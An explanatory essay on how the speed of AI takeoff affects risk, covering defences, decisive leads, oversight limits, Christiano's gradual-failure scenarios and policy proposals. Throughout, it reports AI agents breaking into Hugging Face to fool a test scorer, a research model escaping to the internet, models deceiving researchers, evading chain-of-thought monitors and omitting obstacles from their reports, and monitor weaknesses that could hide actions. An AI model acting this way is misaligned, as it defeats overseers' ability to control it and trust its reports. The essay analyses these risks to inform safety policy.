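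Chan and colleagues think that cyber defence could keep pace with attack, because both are largely digital. But defenders' human procedures may slow them down. An attacker can use a newly discovered flaw within minutes, while a hospital might need weeks to test a software update before installing it. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) also notes that defenders will need time to find and build the right AI tools. Most organisations lack the in-house AI experts that Hugging Face had.

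If many companies and governments have powerful AI, they may keep each other in check. Karnofsky thinks this would restrain one aggressive company or country, but not AIs that side with each other against people. His answer depends on the motive he has assumed, because if AIs from different developers don't share a goal, many of his 300 million copies would be helping the defence. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence for each view. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated without instructions, but a model from another developer helped reconstruct what they had done.

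Early warnings may help people respond in time. Karnofsky expects some warnings, but points out that revolutions can turn from quiet discontent into open fighting quickly once people see a chance of success. Cotra adds that the agents in July tried to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Future agents might hide better, so she isn't sure there will be another warning as clear.

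### Restricting access and power

Developers can limit who uses their most dangerous models. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic offer their most capable cyber models only through special access programmes. This makes misuse harder, though perhaps not for long. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that puts open models, which anyone can download, about four months behind the best closed ones.

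Smuggling also weakens limits on hardware. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power for AI. Smuggling on that scale still costs money and takes time, so the restrictions may delay a determined government and stop most smaller groups.

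Restrictions on customers would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the agents belonged to the developer. One reader of Cotra's post asked why OpenAI hadn't run the test on machines with no internet connection. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring isolated networks for some tests of this kind.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same idea more widely. They argue for restricting an AI system's power, meaning its ability to change the world, rather than its intelligence. For example, an AI that schedules hospital appointments doesn't need to control the drug pumps. If it can't reach them, a more intelligent version is not much more dangerous. This approach doesn't require anyone to know how intelligent AI will become.

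There are two main difficulties. First, the agents in July gained access that nobody had meant to give them, so formal permissions are only as effective as the security that enforces them. Second, people may choose to give AI more power because it is profitable. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that maintain strict human oversight to lose out to firms that don't. In that case, one careful company can't solve the problem, and a rule would have to bind its competitors too.

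Narayanan and Kapoor's advice is still useful even if they are wrong about how capable AI will become. It is weakest against a system that can defeat the restrictions, and more realistic for AI only somewhat above human level.

### If prediction has a low ceiling

Chaos makes some things impossible for any intelligence to forecast, so elaborate plots are less likely to work. It also leads AI Impacts to doubt some exotic threats. A superintelligence might threaten to torture thousands of simulated copies of someone, leaving that person unsure whether they were one of the copies. The threat fails if nobody can make a good enough copy.

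Low ceilings would also limit one of the ways Karnofsky says AIs could make money. AI Impacts suggests treating financial markets as "anti-inductive", meaning that patterns tend to disappear once traders start to exploit them. A few AI traders might become rich, but 300 million copies using the same methods would mostly compete with each other. They would have to earn most of their income from ordinary work, such as writing software.

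The rest of Karnofsky's argument would be largely unaffected, because he assumes only human-level foresight. Misuse often requires little prediction, since someone who releases a virus doesn't have to know whom it will infect. Gradual loss of influence requires even less, because a firm will replace a manager with a cheaper AI even if the AI forecasts no better.

Unpredictability also makes defence harder. OpenAI did not foresee that 1,200 separate agents would organise themselves. If there were a low limit on how well such behaviour can be predicted, some surprises of this kind would be unavoidable, however carefully developers studied their systems beforehand.

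## How much does a fast takeoff add to the danger?

Some arguments for AI risk depend heavily on the speed of takeoff and others hardly at all. A capable model could help a terrorist make a virus whether its developers took two months or ten years to build it. Gradual loss of human influence takes time, because firms and governments have to hand over their work piece by piece. By contrast, a single system could overpower everyone else only if nobody could catch up with it or stop it in time.

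In most other cases the danger exists at any pace, but speed makes it harder to handle. A fast takeoff leaves less time to correct mistakes and for society to build defences, increases the leading developer's advantage, and weakens human oversight. The examples below use a pace ten times today's, the pace at the end of Chan and colleagues' 17-month main example.

### Less time to correct mistakes

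Outside investigators published their account of the July attack on Hugging Face about six weeks later. At ten times today's pace, AI would improve in those six weeks as much as it now does in more than a year, so the findings would describe long-outdated systems. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, warns that researchers may have very little time to study systems near human level and apply what they learn to stronger ones.

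This concern is behind the claim that alignment must succeed on the first try. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers who find a fault now can retrain the model or go back to an earlier version. Lermen argues that these options may disappear once a misaligned system can hide its intentions and prevent its own replacement. Adler contrasts alignment with space travel in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A team that fails to land a spacecraft can pay for another attempt, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that losing control of a superintelligence could kill everyone.

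However quickly AI advances, there would be a first system capable of irreversible harm, so the danger doesn't strictly require a fast takeoff. But speed affects how well developers can prepare for that system. Suppose they build ten generations of AI between human level and that system. If each generation takes six months, they have five years to learn from their mistakes. At ten times the pace, they have six months in total, or about 18 days per generation.

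The extra time from a slower takeoff helps only if the dangerous flaw already appears in weaker systems. Whatever its goals, a system that couldn't win a conflict with people has a reason to behave well until it can, so its flaws may stay hidden. But some flaws do appear early. For example, AI agents broke into Hugging Face to fool a test scorer.

### A bigger lead

Bostrom calls a lead "decisive" if it is large enough to let its owner dominate the world. How close a six-month lead comes to that depends on the pace of progress. Chan and colleagues use a figure of 4.5 months for how long the efficiency of AI software takes to double at today's pace. At that rate, a company six months ahead of a rival with the same number of chips would have software about 2.5 times as efficient.

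| Pace of progress | Leader's software compared with its rival's |
|---|---|
| Today's pace | 2.5 times as efficient |
| Chan and colleagues' example, when the leader's pace reaches ten times today's | 39 times as efficient |
| Ten times today's pace for the whole six months | 10,000 times as efficient |

Six months is 1.33 doublings at today's pace and 13.3 at ten times that pace. The middle figure is much lower than the last because the leader was still speeding up during those six months. All three assume the rival follows the same path six months later and copies nothing, though it would probably copy a lot.

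Even in the last row, the rival will match the leader's present abilities in six months unless the leader prevents it. The lead is therefore decisive only if the leader can use it within six months. Sabotaging a rival's data centre might take hours, but raising an army or building factories would take much longer.

Christiano made a related calculation in the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014). If a project with a billion-dollar budget became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. A 10,000-fold increase would give it only a modest share of world output. AI companies have grown since then, and one spending $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold increase to reach that same size. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. For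 slower changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

*Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's blog summary of Bostrom's chapter, reports his view that exponential growth after the crossover makes the leading project more likely to get a decisive advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast". Kokotajlo defends this view with historical examples in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). If growth were 10 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of three years might be decisive, and if it were 100 times faster, about four months might be enough. Either lead would equal about 30 years of progress at the Industrial Revolution's pace. Kokotajlo describes this as an argument by analogy and at best one argument among many.

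The analogy is weaker if rivals can buy or steal the leader's technology, or form an alliance against it. Participants in Grace's discussion similarly disagreed about the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires. One pointed out that a few hundred Spaniards had defeated millions of people, while others credited disease and the many local people who joined the Spaniards. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could also find human allies.

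The prospect of a decisive lead could be dangerous even if nobody achieves one. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, imagines that the United States is on track to reach superintelligence three months before China. If China believed that those three months would give the United States a decisive lead, it might consider attacking American data centres first. If AI progressed at today's pace, a three-month lead would hardly be worth a war.

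### Less human oversight

Lermen estimates how much work human overseers would have to check. An AI agent on current hardware can generate about 1,000 tokens a second, so 10,000 agents would produce roughly 10^12 tokens a day. A thousand people working full time could read about 10^8 words a day, or about one ten-thousandth of that output. If computing power keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, as it has recently, this share would fall to about one millionth after four years.

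Lermen's calculation assumes that AI does the research, but not that progress accelerates, so most of this problem would also arise in a slow takeoff. Acceleration would make it worse because people would have to decide more often whether to train or use the next model. A safety board that now reviews a major model every six months would have to review one every 18 days.

Overseers can check a sample of an AI's actions, as auditors check a sample of a company's accounts. A random sample of one action in 10,000 would almost certainly reveal a common fault. But it would miss a single act of sabotage 9,999 times out of 10,000, so people would need AI monitors to search the rest.

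Many of these monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and they may become less useful as models improve. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. The newer model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system that helps to build its successor could pass on its own goals, so an undetected flaw could spread.

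Automation could also help researchers solve these problems. Lermen expects it to help less with alignment than with capabilities, because a computer can score a program or a proof more easily than it can score honesty. If AI made capability research ten times faster but alignment research only three times faster, alignment would fall behind. If both became ten times faster, alignment would keep pace, but people would still have less time to understand the results. The Claude agents that helped a weaker model supervise a stronger one are an encouraging example, though that problem had an unusually clear measure of success.

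### Less time to build defences

Society can prepare for some threats only by building laboratories, passing laws or training people. Suppose a defence takes D years to build, and at today's pace people would have W years of warning before the threat arrived. If progress is s times faster and people start building when the warning comes, they will be unprotected for

D − W/s

years, or not at all if the result is zero or less. The table assumes two years of warning at today's pace.

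| Time needed to build the defence | Time unprotected at today's pace | Time unprotected at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | none | 10 months |
| 3 years | 1 year | 2.8 years |
| 10 years | 8 years | 9.8 years |

Acceleration can lengthen the gap by at most two years, the length of the original warning. It adds 1.8 years for both of the slower defences in the table, which almost triples the gap for the three-year defence but increases it by less than a quarter for the ten-year one. At either pace, people can shorten the gap by starting before the warning comes. AI can also speed up some defences, particularly software repairs.

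The danger also depends on the order of discoveries. Chan and colleagues worry that models able to help with biological weapons could arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse. They also think society could have more time than these figures suggest. AI might become superhuman in fields such as mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, and experiments, supply chains and regulation might keep even a generally superhuman AI from changing the world quickly.

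### Catastrophe without a sudden leap

Christiano expects progress to be continuous, but he doesn't think that makes it safe. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two problems that could develop over years in full view, and rejects the usual picture of one malicious system that takes its creators by surprise.

The first comes from training machines to pursue whatever people can easily measure. A police force might use AI to reduce reported crime. The AI could do this by preventing crime or by discouraging victims from reporting it. At first, people would notice the problem and choose a better measure. As the systems became more complicated, people would need AI to find the faults as well, and would have to judge that AI by simple measures too. Businesses and governments would increasingly produce good figures without achieving what the figures were meant to measure. There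 might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone badly wrong.

The second problem is that some systems may learn to seek influence. Doing well in training is a good way to gain influence, so training would reward these systems along with the honest ones. Christiano says he doesn't know how common influence-seeking systems would be. They would make themselves useful while they depended on people, with occasional exceptions, such as an automated company taking its customers' money and disappearing.

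Such incidents would be warnings, but a country that responded by giving up AI would quickly fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. If people contained the small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to make them accept that disadvantage. Eventually, once society could no longer run without its automated systems, a war or a serious cyberattack could cause many of them to fail at once. Humans could also lose control without bloodshed, with generals discovering that their automated forces no longer obeyed orders.

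Christiano admits that any precise version of this story is very unlikely. It depends on influence-seeking systems being common, surviving attempts to remove them, and failing together. He thinks a fast takeoff would make the problems worse, but he is worried even if people have several years. If progress is fast enough, he expects the same basic problems to occur inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world.

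### Is a slow takeoff safer?

A slow takeoff could still be dangerous because of misuse and the pressures Christiano describes. It could even make some problems worse, because more people would have access to dangerous models for longer, and society would have more time to become dependent on AI.

But a slow takeoff would be less dangerous than a fast one if the extra time were useful. Time helps if clear warnings come, people act on them, and their actions work. If the chances of these are 80%, 50% and 50%, extra time would prevent one catastrophe in five, but it would prevent almost none if people almost never act. The disagreement is therefore largely about how people respond to warnings. OpenAI received several in 2026.

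Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company then kept its largest planned training runs on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI said meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays".

These measures didn't prevent another escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some of them reached the live internet, though OpenAI said it had found no easy way for them to do this undetected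 by its monitors. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked.

OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests.

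This is evidence that warnings can prompt action. OpenAI delayed valuable work after incidents that had caused no known deaths, and it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra before customers could use it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have said it would make sense to pace development.

The evidence is limited, though, because the pauses were short and one company imposed them on itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the repairs. GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than two months after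 OpenAI shelved its predecessor. In OpenAI's tests, the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

OpenAI was concerned about competition throughout. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the urgency of advancing and of preparing for similar development elsewhere. Faster progress would increase this pressure. A rival that keeps working during an 11-day pause improves its software by about 6% at today's pace, but would improve it by about 75% at ten times that pace, making the pause much harder for a company to accept.

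### Which policies depend on acceleration?

Chan and colleagues want governments to find out how far companies have automated AI research, develop ways to control an acceleration, and prepare society for its effects. Many of their proposals would be useful even if no acceleration came.

| Proposal | If progress stays steady | If progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Better medical defences against pandemics | Useful against natural outbreaks and misuse of AI | Needed in advance, because there may be no time to build them later |
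| Outside evaluation, incident reports and isolated test networks | Useful, because AI agents have already escaped from tests | More important, because mistakes can spread to later models faster |
| Legal limits on government use of AI, and access to AI for citizens | Protect against a gradual concentration of power | Protect against a sudden one |
| Reports on how much AI research is automated and how companies divide their spending | Provide evidence that no explosion is under way | Help to detect one early |
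| A speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities | Little effect if set above the normal pace | Gives people more time to respond |
| War games about an intelligence explosion, and plans to deter rivals from starting one | Little direct use | Could prevent a war caused by fear or misunderstanding |

The last two proposals make sense mainly if acceleration is likely. Chan and colleagues mention a "speed limit", a cap on how much capabilities may increase within a given period. A high cap would be a small burden if nobody ever reached it, but regulators would need a reliable measure of capability, as well as information that companies keep private. If the limit had been set at twice the earlier pace, Anthropic might already be at it, judging by METR's estimate.

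Some of these powers could also do harm. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except one it favoured. Threatening a rival over its automated research could start a conflict about an intelligence explosion that was never going to happen, so governments should want good evidence of acceleration before making such threats.

Governments need much less evidence to justify reporting requirements than other measures. Companies already hold many of the figures, which would help governments decide which other measures they need. Chan and colleagues want governments to set up this reporting before an intelligence explosion begins, because rules negotiated during one could be far out of date by the time officials agreed on them.
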